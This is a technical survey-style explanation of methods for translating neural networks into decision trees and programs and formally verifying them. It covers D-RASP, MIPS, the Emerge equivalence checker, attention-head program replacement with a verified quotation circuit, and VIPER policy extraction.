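*Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) turns the linear pieces of a ReLU network into a decision tree called a typed affine decision structure. Each internal node tests a linear inequality on the input, and each leaf holds the affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) that the network computes for inputs that reach that leaf.

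Their example is a continuous version of exclusive-or. The output should be close to 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and close to 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The function |x₁ − x₂| does this, and a network with two hidden units can compute it:

N(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The translation runs the network on symbols instead of numbers. After the first layer, the hidden units hold x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Each ReLU then splits the calculation into two branches, one where it keeps its value and one where it outputs zero. The last layer adds the results:

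| x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0? | x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0? | Output | Inputs that reach this leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | x₁ = x₂ |
| yes | no | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ > x₂ |
| no | yes | x₂ − x₁ | x₁ < x₂ |
| no | no | 0 | none |

No input fails both tests, so the leaf for that case is unnecessary. The leaf for x₁ = x₂ is also unnecessary, because x₁ − x₂ is zero there. The remaining tree has a single test and outputs x₁ − x₂ if x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ − x₁ otherwise.

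Schlüter and colleagues prove that the tree and the network give the same output on every real input. The proof goes layer by layer. An affine layer changes only the functions at the leaves, and a ReLU adds a test for whether it passes its input through or outputs zero. Their simplifications also preserve the function, because they only remove tests whose results earlier tests already determine, or merge nodes that compute the same thing.

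Once two models are trees, we can subtract one from the other. Each leaf of the difference tree covers the inputs that reach a given pair of leaves, one from each model, and holds the difference between their affine functions. The models are equivalent if this difference is zero at every leaf that some input can reach. If they aren't equivalent, the tree describes every input on which they disagree, whereas a verifier usually returns a single counterexample.

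Schlüter and colleagues tried this on two larger networks they had trained on exclusive-or with different settings. The outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre of the square, far from the four corners that define the task. They then turned both networks into classifiers that return 1 when the output is at least 0.5. The classifiers agreed at the centre, where the outputs had differed most, and disagreed mainly along the borders between the two classes. The size of the differences alone would not have shown where the answers changed.

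### How large the tree becomes

Each ReLU can double the number of leaves, but many of the resulting paths are impossible. In ReLU(3 · ReLU(x) + 2), for instance, the outer unit always receives at least 2, so only two of the four patterns can occur. *Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) uses linear programs to find paths whose tests no input can satisfy together. Cutting such a path early also removes everything below it.

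Schlüter translated 3,000 small networks, two to four layers deep with 5 to 20 units per layer, trained on six datasets. Impossible paths appeared in every architecture and were more common in deeper layers. In the first hidden layer, however, they can occur only if the layer has more units than the network has inputs. If an image classifier's first layer has 100 units reading 784 pixels and its weights are generic, all 2¹⁰⁰ activation patterns (about 10³⁰) occur for some real-valued input. Limiting the pixels to their legal range may rule some of these out, but there is little reason to expect a tree of manageable size.

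Even a tree with few leaves can be hard to read, because each leaf of an image classifier's tree holds a function with 784 weights per output. Schlüter's software can translate the network over only a chosen region, such as a two-dimensional slice of the input space. The result is exact within the slice. For a classifier, the software can also merge neighbouring leaves that give the same class, although in a preliminary test this seldom simplified more than the last few levels of the tree.

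The theorems assume exact real arithmetic. As in path enumeration, a solver that rounds may wrongly treat a thin region as empty, and the translation would then delete a leaf that some inputs reach.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

RASP is a programming language whose basic operations mirror those of a transformer. Huang and colleagues define a dialect called D-RASP, for "Decompiled RASP", and translate transformers with the design of GPT-2 into it. A D-RASP program starts with two variables, *token* and *pos*, which record the token and the position number at each place in the text. It then uses four operations:

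- *select* scores how relevant each position is to the current one.
- *aggregate* turns the scores into attention weights and takes a weighted average of a variable.
- *element_wise_op* applies a function at each position separately, as a transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks do.
- *project* turns a variable into logits for the next token.

The translation works because a transformer adds its intermediate results together. At the start, the numbers at position i are E · tokenᵢ + P · posᵢ, where E and P are learned tables. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying two such sums, with a learned matrix M between them. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

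score(i, j) = tokenᵢᵀ(EᵀME)tokenⱼ + tokenᵢᵀ(EᵀMP)posⱼ + posᵢᵀ(PᵀME)tokenⱼ + posᵢᵀ(PᵀMP)posⱼ

Each term becomes one *select* line. The expansion is exact, and the new matrices are easier to read than M because their rows and columns correspond to tokens and positions. For example, an entry of EᵀME is the contribution to the score when one token attends to another. The same expansion works in later layers, with more terms.

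Huang and colleagues prove that the full program has exactly the same outputs as the transformer, provided that layer normalisation is linear. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers at each position:

(x − x̄) / √(σ² + small constant) · γ + β

Here x̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of those numbers, and γ and β are learned. The divisor depends on the input, so the scores no longer separate into fixed terms. The theorem therefore assumes that a constant γ′ can replace both the divisor and γ:

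(x − x̄) · γ′ + β

Trained transformers don't satisfy this condition exactly. Huang and colleagues fit γ′ to keep the outputs close to the original's, so the theorem covers a linearised copy of the network. Only measurement can show how closely the copy matches the original network. Other researchers have fine-tuned language models to work with linear normalisation with little loss of performance, but fine-tuning also changes the network.

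The full program isn't readable either. It contains each MLP block as an unexplained function, and its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten if the translation also splits every MLP block into one operation per variable. Each head then needs a *select* line for every pair of variables, so the program becomes about a hundred times longer with each layer. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer model translated to 56 lines and a four-layer model to 16,201,616. By the same formula, GPT-2 small, with twelve layers of twelve heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

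### Simplifying the program

Removing an impossible path from a decision tree can't change its output. Huang and colleagues' simplifications of D-RASP can, so they have to measure the effect. The process has three stages:

1. Prune the program. Each connection gets a trainable gate, and training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the KL divergence from the original network low. Constants replace the removed inputs. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes whole groups of them.
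2. Replace the MLP functions. The method tries to split each one into functions of a single variable, which it fits again, and then tries to substitute a known primitive, such as one that keeps only the largest entry of a list.
3. Replace the matrices in *select* and *project* with simple patterns, such as "the key token equals the query token" or "the key is one position before the query". If no pattern works, the method looks for a sparse matrix of whole numbers.

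A simplified program passes if its match accuracy against the original network is at least 90% on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. Huang and colleagues say they chose this threshold by common sense. They prune with different settings and keep the shortest program that passes.

For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, both the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program shrank to three lines. The first line averages the tokens, which gives the frequency of each symbol. The second uses these frequencies as logits, and the third turns the logits into probabilities. On the string "babc", b has a frequency of 0.5 and a and c each have 0.25, so the answer is b.

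This convincingly explains how the networks usually work, but they also make mistakes. On strings of more than 100 tokens, the one-layer network answered 1.6% of inputs wrongly. A program that always finds the most frequent symbol easily passes the 90% threshold, but it disagrees with the network on all of these errors, so reading it doesn't reveal when the network fails.

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. They tried many architectures for each task and kept the network that performed best on the longer strings. The table shows which tasks yielded a program.

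| Type of task | Program found | No program found |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms (11) | Most frequent symbol; binary majority; three interleaved binary majorities; sorting; counting; copying distinct tokens; copying them in reverse; copying strings in which no pair of adjacent tokens repeats | Copying with free repetition; parity; binary addition |
| Formal languages (17) | Nine, including brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep | Eight, including brackets nested up to 3 deep and bit strings without three zeros in a row |

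Among the algorithms, the networks that yielded programs were those that had learned a rule that carried over to longer strings. The best network for addition got only half the sums right even at the lengths it had trained on, so there was probably no short program to find. Among the formal languages, five networks were 100% accurate at every length but still yielded no program, because making layer normalisation linear changed too many of their answers. One of the five was for brackets nested up to three deep, although the networks for depths two and four did yield programs.

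Whether a program can be extracted also depends on the particular network. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each algorithmic task, starting from different random weights, and could extract a program from all ten for sorting but from only one for counting. The table therefore shows what is possible with a suitable network, and extraction may fail for a developer who has to explain one particular network.

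Six networks were almost perfect on strings of up to 50 tokens but failed on longer ones. Huang and colleagues tried simplifying these again, requiring a match only up to 50 tokens, and three of the six passed. Programs for those three wouldn't explain why the networks fail on longer strings, because the programs don't match the networks there.

Only the translation of the linearised network into the full program has a proof. The steps from the trained network to its linearised copy and from the full program to the short one are supported only by measurements. Match accuracy compares the short program directly with the trained network, so it includes the errors from every step. But it is estimated from random samples, and it allows the two to disagree on one input in ten.

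A developer who needs more assurance can treat the short program as a new model and apply the earlier checks to it. For binary majority, there are only about two million strings of up to 20 bits, so running both models on all of them would be quick.

### Programs accepted for solving the task

MIPS, an automated method that turns recurrent networks into Python, also starts with exact rewrites, but the result is no longer guaranteed to match the network once MIPS rounds weights and replaces hidden states with whole numbers. For example, if the hidden values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, MIPS can write each one as 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 or 5. In a trained network, the values usually lie only near such a grid.

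Michaud and colleagues accepted programs for 32 of 62 tasks, requiring each program to perform its task with 100% accuracy. This threshold is stricter than the 90% for D-RASP, but it applies to correct answers, whereas D-RASP programs have to reproduce the network's answers, including wrong ones. The networks also had perfect test scores, so each network and its program should agree on nearly all inputs similar to the test inputs.

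However, a program can pass this test without any connection to the network. Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, which wrote its programs from examples of each task. It solved 30 tasks, including 19 of the 32 that MIPS solved. On those 19, passing the test doesn't show whether a program was extracted from the network or written independently.

Proving equivalence for MIPS would require a small region around each grid point. A verifier would have to show that, from any hidden state in one region, every possible input leads to the region the program predicts and produces the matching output. By induction, the program would then match the network on sequences of any length. The check would also catch slow drift, like the shrinking hidden state in the earlier automaton example.

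The Discrete Transformer, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, makes extraction easier by changing the network before training. Huang and colleagues group it with other transformer variants that use features such as discrete representations and attention weights so that people can interpret them symbolically. Such a network has less continuous detail to round away, so a program extracted from it should be able to match it more closely. But the match would be evidence only about the specially built network, not about an ordinary transformer already trained and deployed, even one that performs the same task. The approach therefore suits developers who intend to deploy the readable model and can accept any loss of performance from the restricted design.

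### Checking restructured code with rewrite rules

Rewriting steps can also connect two existing models that perform the same calculation in different ways. Companies often run a language model on software that is faster than the reference version. The faster version may store the weights in a different layout or combine several operations into one. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) uses a tool called Emerge to compare models in Hugging Face's Transformers library with the same models in vLLM, a library built for speed.

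A rewrite rule states that two expressions always give the same result. One of Emerge's rules is

linear(a, transpose(c), b) ⇔ addmm(b, a, c)

Both sides multiply a by c and add b. The letters can stand for any intermediate results of suitable shape, so the rule applies wherever this pattern occurs. Some rules hold only under a condition. For example, one library cuts a table into pieces 512 columns wide, while the other cuts it into three equal pieces. The results are the same for a table with 1,536 columns, but with 1,500 columns the first method gives pieces of 512, 512 and 476, and the second gives three pieces of 500.

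Emerge puts both implementations into one joint graph, in which each node is an input, a weight table or an operation. It groups nodes into classes of values that it has established as equal, and proceeds as follows:

1. Match the inputs and weights. If one library stores a weight table on its side, Emerge adds a transpose to line the two up.
2. Spread the equalities. If a and b are in the same class, then f(a) and f(b) must also be equal, so Emerge merges their classes. This can trigger further merges all the way down the graph.
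3. When the merging stops, run both implementations on the same input and look for nodes that are still in different classes but have matching values.
4. Try to justify each such match with an existing rule. If none fits, propose a new one by tracing both nodes back to values they share, and keep the rule as general as possible.
5. Validate the new rule, merge the two nodes and return to the second step.

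The implementations count as equivalent once their outputs are in the same class. A numerical match only suggests a rule, which Emerge must validate before merging anything.

Emerge proves rules about simple arithmetic with an SMT solver. For operations that only rearrange a table, it gives every entry its own symbol and checks that each symbol ends up in the same place on both sides of the rule. Neither method works for fused operations, such as an attention calculation that runs as a single block of specialised code, so Emerge tests rules about these on random inputs that satisfy the rule's conditions.

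Zhan and colleagues established equivalence for models from five families, taking from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to about six minutes for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. They used 86 rules, counting a rule once for each model that needed it. Emerge proved 64 of them and only tested the other 22. Many of the tested rules concern attention, which occurs in every layer, so a conclusion about a whole model probably depends on at least one of them. A false rule would be serious because its consequences would spread through the graph, but Zhan and colleagues saw no case of this.

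Emerge also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new problems that developers later confirmed. In one of these, both libraries ignored a GPT-2 attention-scaling setting when they used certain fast attention code. Two of the three bugs it missed were in code that the test inputs never triggered, such as special handling for very long prompts. Emerge builds its graph from actual runs, so it can miss differences that appear only on rare inputs.

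The equivalence check compares the functions in exact arithmetic and ignores rounding. Two implementations that pass can therefore still produce different text, as the earlier experiments with number formats and hardware showed.

The method depends on the two implementations having the same weights, so that most intermediate values in one have an exact counterpart in the other and there are true rules to find. A student network trained to imitate a teacher has different weights, and usually none of its intermediate values equals any of the teacher's. Loosening the tolerance wouldn't help, because approximate equality isn't transitive, and after a few hundred merges the values in one class could be far apart.

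In a hybrid model, where code replaces a few attention heads, rewrite rules could in principle prove that everything before the first replaced head is unchanged. After that head, the values differ slightly from the original's, so developers need to bound the difference numerically or test the outputs.

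## Replacing attention heads with programs and verifying the circuit

When code replaces some of a transformer's attention heads, the hybrid model can perform almost as well as the original on average and still give different answers on particular inputs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced large shares of the heads in several language models and measured average performance. In the closest published case of formally checked distillation from a language model, Somani installed programs in two heads of one model, for one task, and proved that the circuit built from them gives the right answer on every prompt in a fixed list.

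### Python programs as attention patterns

Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' attention weights and left the rest of each head unchanged. They recorded every head's weights on simple stories in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each head, they gave a summary of the strongest weights to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, and asked it for a Python function that predicts the weights from the text alone. Claude revised each program once, after seeing where it fit well and where it fit badly. The final library of 1,664 programs, one for each head, cost about $150.

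Their measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

Here A holds the head's real weights and Â holds the program's. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the previous token and 0.2 on the first, and the program puts all its weight on the previous token, the minima add up to 0.8 and the maxima to 1.2, so the IoU is 0.67.

The best program for a head was often one written for a different head. Choosing the best program from the whole library raised the average IoU from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama. Many of these heads put most of their weight on the first token, so one simple program fits many of them, though it may miss what a particular head does on the remaining tokens.

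Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with programs in place of heads, starting with the best-fitting programs. Replacing 25% of the heads in the three GPT-style models raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing 30 to 40% of the heads caused no significant loss of accuracy. But Hayes and colleagues used only 200 questions per benchmark, so an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. Accuracy can also stay the same when many individual answers change, as with quantised models.

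The share of heads replaced also overstates how much behaviour the programs explain, because many of the heads that programs fit best can be removed with little effect. As a control, Hayes and colleagues set the same heads' outputs to zero. This raised perplexity more than the programs did in GPT-2 and Llama, but in TinyLlama there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were zeroed. On the benchmarks, zeroing heads worked as well as replacing them until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were zeroed.

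In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) went further and gave 25% of a model's heads fixed attention weights that ignore the text. Making this change halfway through training a 124-million-parameter model raised its final perplexity by only 0.77%. Unlike the Python hybrids, their model could adapt during the rest of its training. Even so, a developer could replace a quarter of a model's heads this way without explaining anything about how the model responds to different words.

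Average measures can also miss damage to a single behaviour. When Somani inadvertently ablated a circuit for closing quotations, perplexity was 25.46, within the study's limit of 28.62, but the full model's agreement on the quotation task fell to 93.75%.

### Four properties to prove

Somani treats a circuit as a set of edges, which are connections between components, and sets the contribution of every deleted edge to zero. The circuit has to choose between two candidate tokens, such as a single and a double quotation mark. A short reference program defines the right choice. Over a finite declared domain, the study then tries to prove four properties:

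- **Functional equivalence:** the circuit and the reference program choose the same candidate on every prompt.
- **Invariance:** prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same answer.
- **Edge necessity:** for every edge in the circuit, there is at least one prompt on which deleting that edge changes the answer.
- **Robustness:** the answer stays the same when every number in the final residual changes by up to ε. The final residual is the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits.

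The first trial used a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The model had two tasks, closing a quotation and choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, each with 128 possible inputs. An SMT solver verified all four properties for a three-edge quotation circuit and a six-edge bracket circuit, with ε = 0.01.

Verification returned "unknown" for a second training run of the same design. The model's normalisation step was piecewise linear, and the proof worked only if a perturbation stayed within one piece. Half of the inputs lay too close to a boundary between pieces, although no answer changed there. A version without normalisation passed at every ε tested and needed fewer constraints, about 66,000 per edge instead of 113,000. Replacing the attention weights with programs reduced this to about 31,000, because the solver no longer had to handle products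 of two unknowns in the attention scores.

### A program that matched its whole dataset

When a circuit is too hard to encode directly, Somani uses a surrogate, a small ReLU network trained to copy it. The circuits came from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a study of transformers trained with most weights fixed at zero. In the paper's circuit for closing strings, an early layer computes one signal that marks the opening quotation mark and another that gives its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

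In Somani's method, announced in *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), the surrogate has to match the circuit on every input in a bounded domain, typically short sequences over a small alphabet. A search then tries programs built from templates such as counters, toggles and small state machines. Finally, an SMT solver looks for an input on which the program and the surrogate differ. A proof about the surrogate applies to the circuit only on inputs where the two match.

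For quotations, the search found a program that agreed with the circuit on 100% of the dataset used to fit and select it. The solver found a three-token counterexample, [!, ", !], for which the circuit and the surrogate choose a single quotation mark and the program chooses a double one. The program is therefore wrong as an explanation of the circuit, although its answer looks sensible because the only quotation mark in the input is double.

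The bracket program passed on its whole bounded domain, but that result may not extend to longer text. Gao and colleagues found that their bracket circuit averages a bracket signal over all the tokens so far, so one bracket counts for a tenth as much in a text ten times as long. On long lists, the circuit and the full model both failed to close nested brackets correctly. A program that keeps an exact count would not make that mistake, so it would disagree with the circuit on those lists.

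### Looking for a small circuit in a larger model

For the main experiment, Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads, and replaced the parts that are hardest to verify. The attention heads used sparsemax instead of softmax. Like softmax, sparsemax produces weights that add up to 1, but it is piecewise linear and sets many weights to exactly zero. LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant, replaced the usual smooth activation function.

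Layer normalisation was the remaining obstacle, because its divisor depends on the input. Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, showed that fine-tuning can remove it from every GPT-2 model with little loss of performance. Somani did the same, replacing the 25 normalisation steps one at a time with fixed scaling and then merging the scaling into neighbouring weights. This raised the loss by only 0.0087. All the changes together raised it by 0.0716 over a standard model trained in the same way, or about 7% in perplexity.

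Somani next searched for small circuits for the two tasks by deleting edges. An early pilot had looked perfect, but its 128 prompts were 16 prompts repeated eight times. Somani then ran three rounds, each with a test set that had not been used to select the circuit, and added the test prompts to the selection set after each round.

| Round | Prompts for selection | New test prompts | Quotation circuit | Bracket circuit |
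|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256/256 | 247/256 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256/256 | 255/256 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511/512 | 512/512 |

The perfect bracket score in round C came from a circuit with 340 edges that kept all 144 attention heads, so it hardly simplified the network. The quotation circuit had 17 edges and missed one prompt, after quotation circuits had made no mistakes in two earlier rounds. A perfect score on 256 prompts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%, so the miss is not surprising.

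Both tasks need the same algorithm, which finds the opening mark and copies its type, so the difference in circuit size must come from how this network happened to spread the two behaviours over its components. A developer therefore can't assume that a simple task has a small circuit.

### The route around the programs

After round C, Somani stopped looking for a circuit that would generalise and declared a fixed domain instead. The domain was all 1,280 prompts from that round, 640 for each type of quotation mark, with none held back for testing.

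The quotation circuit contained two attention heads, 7.11 (head 11 in layer 7) and 9.0. For each head, Somani searched for a program that could replace its attention weights, using a restricted language that can refer only to token identities and positions. The learned matrices that read and write the information stayed in place. A program had to preserve every required answer on the 1,280 prompts.

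Installing the programs without further training left the full model with 23 errors. Two attempts to retrain the whole model around them, each lasting 10,000 steps, failed to remove all the errors. After a bug fix and a change to the training objective, another run produced a model that answered every prompt correctly. But removing both programs from that model changed none of its answers, so it didn't need them.

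The same thing had happened in the 8,000-parameter model. Penalties for ignoring the programs worked there, but only after the behaviour moved into another head and Somani replaced that head too. In the larger model, such penalties made the answers less decisive but didn't change any of them.

Somani then checked whether retraining had created this bypass. In the untouched model, setting the outputs of heads 7.11 and 9.0 to zero still left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, or 98.1%. Ablating the whole selected circuit left only 710 correct, not far above the 640 that a model would get by always giving the same answer. The bypass around the two heads had therefore existed before retraining. All 23 errors after the programs were installed fell among the 24 prompts that the bypass got wrong, so retraining had only needed to repair those errors.

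Language models are known to have backup routes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines them in GPT-2 small, on the earlier task of naming the recipient. Removing the three main heads reduces the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone barely reveals the backups. It places a backup head above an ordinary head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gong and colleagues instead rank heads by how much their importance grows once the main three are gone, which raises the figure to 94%. A developer could run that check before installing any program.

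The count of 1,256 also depends on replacing the heads' outputs with zero. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that zero is not a neutral value. For example, if a component outputs 3 for a double quotation mark and 1 for a single one, the value that favours neither is 2, and setting the output to 0 pushes it past the value for a single mark. Copying in the output from a prompt with the opposite mark would be a more controlled test, and might leave fewer than 1,256 answers correct.

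### Calibration that cannot create a bypass

Somani's solution was to freeze every parameter outside the two program heads and train only parameters whose effect disappears when the programs are removed. Let R(M) be the model M with the programs' outputs set to zero. Then

R(M after training)(x) = R(M before training)(x) for every input x

This holds for any training data and any number of steps, because R(M) contains no trained parameter that can affect its output. Hashes of the frozen parameters, taken before and after training, confirm that none changed.

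In a simplified case where contributions add up, suppose the frozen network favours the wrong quotation mark by 0.4 on some prompt, and the program adds 0.3 in favour of the right one. The answer is still wrong by 0.1. If calibration doubles the program's output, the answer becomes right by 0.2. Removing the program brings back the original error of 0.4. Ordinary retraining could instead have changed the frozen part until it was right without the program.

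Somani tried three increasingly flexible adjustments: one multiplier for each head, a separate multiplier for each channel, and full retraining of the matrices that read and write information in the two heads. With each adjustment, both the full model and the circuit by itself got all 1,280 answers right. Removing the programs left 1,256 correct in every case, as before. The final version uses the retrained matrices because they gave the lowest perplexity of the three, 25.57, compared with 24.67 for the model without programs.

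The method prevents a new bypass but doesn't remove the old one. Removing both programs changes the full model's answer on only 24 of the 1,280 prompts. Head 9.0 was unnecessary, since deleting it changed no answers. Somani had planned to require that each program head be individually necessary, but openly dropped that requirement after seeing the result, reasoning that calibration shouldn't create a dependence the original network never had.

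### The three-edge circuit

A final search for edges removed head 9.0 and left a chain:

token embeddings → first MLP block → program head 7.11 → logits

This resembles the circuit that Gao and colleagues found, in which an early layer detects the quotation mark and a later head copies its type.

Somani verified the chain one prompt at a time. Fixing the prompt also fixes the program's selection, and calculating with exact fractions shows whether each LeakyReLU receives a positive or a negative number. The circuit then reduces to ordinary arithmetic on known numbers. An older encoding, which kept all the intermediate variables, took about 494 seconds to build for one prompt and would have needed roughly a week for all 1,280. The new method took 66.61 seconds for all the prompts and all four properties. The two encodings gave the same results on the eight prompts used to compare them.

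All four properties passed, with robustness at ε = 0.01. To see how the robustness proof works, let u and v be the lists of weights that turn the final residual into the logits for the right and the wrong answer. If m(x) is the right answer's lead on prompt x, the robustness radius is

ρ(x) = m(x) / Σᵢ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

Changing the i-th number in the residual by ε changes the lead by at most ε · |uᵢ − vᵢ|. In the worst case, all these changes reduce the lead, so it falls to zero when ε reaches ρ(x).

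Take a made-up residual with three numbers, (0.1, 0.2, 0.14), and weights

double mark: u = (1.5, −0.5, 0.5)

single mark: v = (−0.5, 0.5, 0)

The logits are 0.12 and 0.05, so the double mark leads by 0.07. The weights differ by 2, −1 and 0.5, and their absolute values add up to 3.5, so the radius is 0.07/3.5 = 0.02. With ε = 0.01, the lead can fall by at most 0.035, to 0.035, so the answer cannot change. Changing the residual by (−0.02, +0.02, −0.02) produces a tie.

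Across the 1,280 prompts, the smallest radius was 0.01515 and the median was 0.0226. Numbers near the model's output have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a change of 0.01 is roughly 3% of that. The guarantee covers disturbances inside the model, such as small rounding errors in the earlier layers, but not changes to the prompt, since one different word could move the residual much further.

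### Limits of the verified claim

The proof covers 1,280 prompts and two candidate tokens. Somani doesn't claim that the circuit is right on any other prompt, and reports that it fails on a short synthetic input outside the list. The proof also doesn't show that either quotation mark would be the model's top choice from its whole vocabulary. There is no verified bracket circuit at this scale.

The proof also doesn't apply to the network Somani started with, because removing normalisation, installing the program and calibrating the model all changed it. The result therefore doesn't show that the original attention head followed the program's rule. The solver compared the circuit with the reference program. The evidence that the circuit matches the calibrated full model is that both gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts, which establishes the match only for those prompts and those two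 tokens.

Before this study, Somani argued in the essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* that formal search will find a counterexample if a bypass exists. In this study, ablation revealed the bypass. The final proof could not have revealed it, because the proof covered only the circuit and the bypass lies outside it.

### What a proof adds to a finite list

Somani accepts that anyone can check functional equivalence on 1,280 prompts by running them, but argues that the other properties, the exact arithmetic, and the explicit counterexamples add something beyond that.

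For this circuit, two of those properties add very little. Invariance follows from functional equivalence whenever the reference program ignores the irrelevant content. Edge necessity is almost automatic in a chain. Deleting any of the three edges cuts the output off from the input, so the circuit gives every prompt the same answer and is wrong on all prompts with one type of quotation mark. This is why exactly 640 prompts showed each edge to be necessary. Edge necessity also doesn't show that the circuit is the smallest possible, for the same reason that the one-at-a-time search by Hadad and colleagues can stop too early. A two-edge circuit that skips the MLP block might work as well.

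The solver can check robustness against infinitely many disturbances of the residual, which testing them one by one could not do. Its exact arithmetic also ensures that rounding did not decide any close answers. But its measured search time was zero, because the construction had already reduced every question to a comparison of known numbers.

Proof is much more valuable when a model has too many possible inputs to test them all. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compared proof with exhaustive testing on small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. The researchers knew that the attention head gives larger numbers much more weight and copies the numbers it attends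 to, so they could prove a result for all inputs by checking only sequences with at most three different numbers. This proof took about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average. A shorter proof, with about 2²¹ operations, guaranteed only 70%.

The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about any part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues warn that these worst cases add up across components, even when the unexplained parts have little effect in practice.

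Somani's circuit might allow a wider proof without that loss. Its MLP block processes each token separately, so if the program selects a single position, the circuit's answer depends only on that position and the token there. With four possible opening tokens and 1,024 positions, 4,096 checks would cover every prompt on which the program selects one of those tokens. A developer would then have to show that the program always selects the right token, which should be feasible for a short program with explicit rules. The proof would still cover only the circuit, and in the full model the backup route also affects the answer.

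## Checking the distilled model against a specification

Somani's solver compared the circuit with a short reference program rather than with the original network. Developers can check any distilled model against a specification in this way. The method suits those who plan to deploy the distilled model, because a perfect copy of a faulty network would have the same faults.

Suppose a network controls the heater in a water tank, and the rule is that the heater must be off whenever the water is at 80 °C or above. The network switches it off only from 82 °C. Program A does the same, while program B switches it off from 78 °C:

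| Water temperature | Source network | Program A | Program B | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 78 °C | on | on | on | on or off |
| 78 °C to just under 80 °C | on | on | off | on or off |
| 80 °C to just under 82 °C | on | on | off | off |
| 82 °C and above | off | off | off | off |

Program A matches the source at every temperature but breaks the rule between 80 and 82 °C. Program B disagrees with the source between 78 and 82 °C but always obeys the rule. An equivalence check would accept A and reject B, even though B is the better replacement. However, a program that never turned the heater on would also obey the rule, so the specification also needs to state what the system should do, such as heat any water below 60 °C.

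Checking the distilled model against a rule is usually easier than checking that it is equivalent to the original network. An equivalence proof has to account for every ReLU in the original network, whereas checking a rule involves only the distilled model. If that model is a decision tree, a solver can check the rule one leaf at a time.

### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, applied this idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Such an agent has a policy, a function that chooses an action in each state. Their method, VIPER, distils a neural policy into a decision tree:

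1. Let the current policy play, and record the states it reaches. The network plays in the first round and the latest tree in later ones.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to the earlier ones and draw a training sample in which the important states appear more often.
4. Train a new tree on the sample and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

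The importance of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's expected total reward from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if it first takes action a and then plays normally. When the ball in a game of Pong is far away, the worst action might lower the expected reward from 20 to 19.8, so the weight is the difference, 0.2. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst action might lower it to 3, for a weight of 17. VIPER therefore gives little weight to disagreements with the network that barely reduce the reward. On Atari Pong, it needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for a similar method without the weights.

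Bastani and colleagues had no mathematical model of how the ball and the opponent move in that game, so they could not prove that the tree wins. They instead calculated how far the inputs could change at five random states before the tree's action changed, which took under three seconds per state. For a neural network trained on the same game, Reluplex, an early verifier, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Verifiers have improved since then. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) covers methods that check neural policies directly, but notes that the task gets harder as policies grow.

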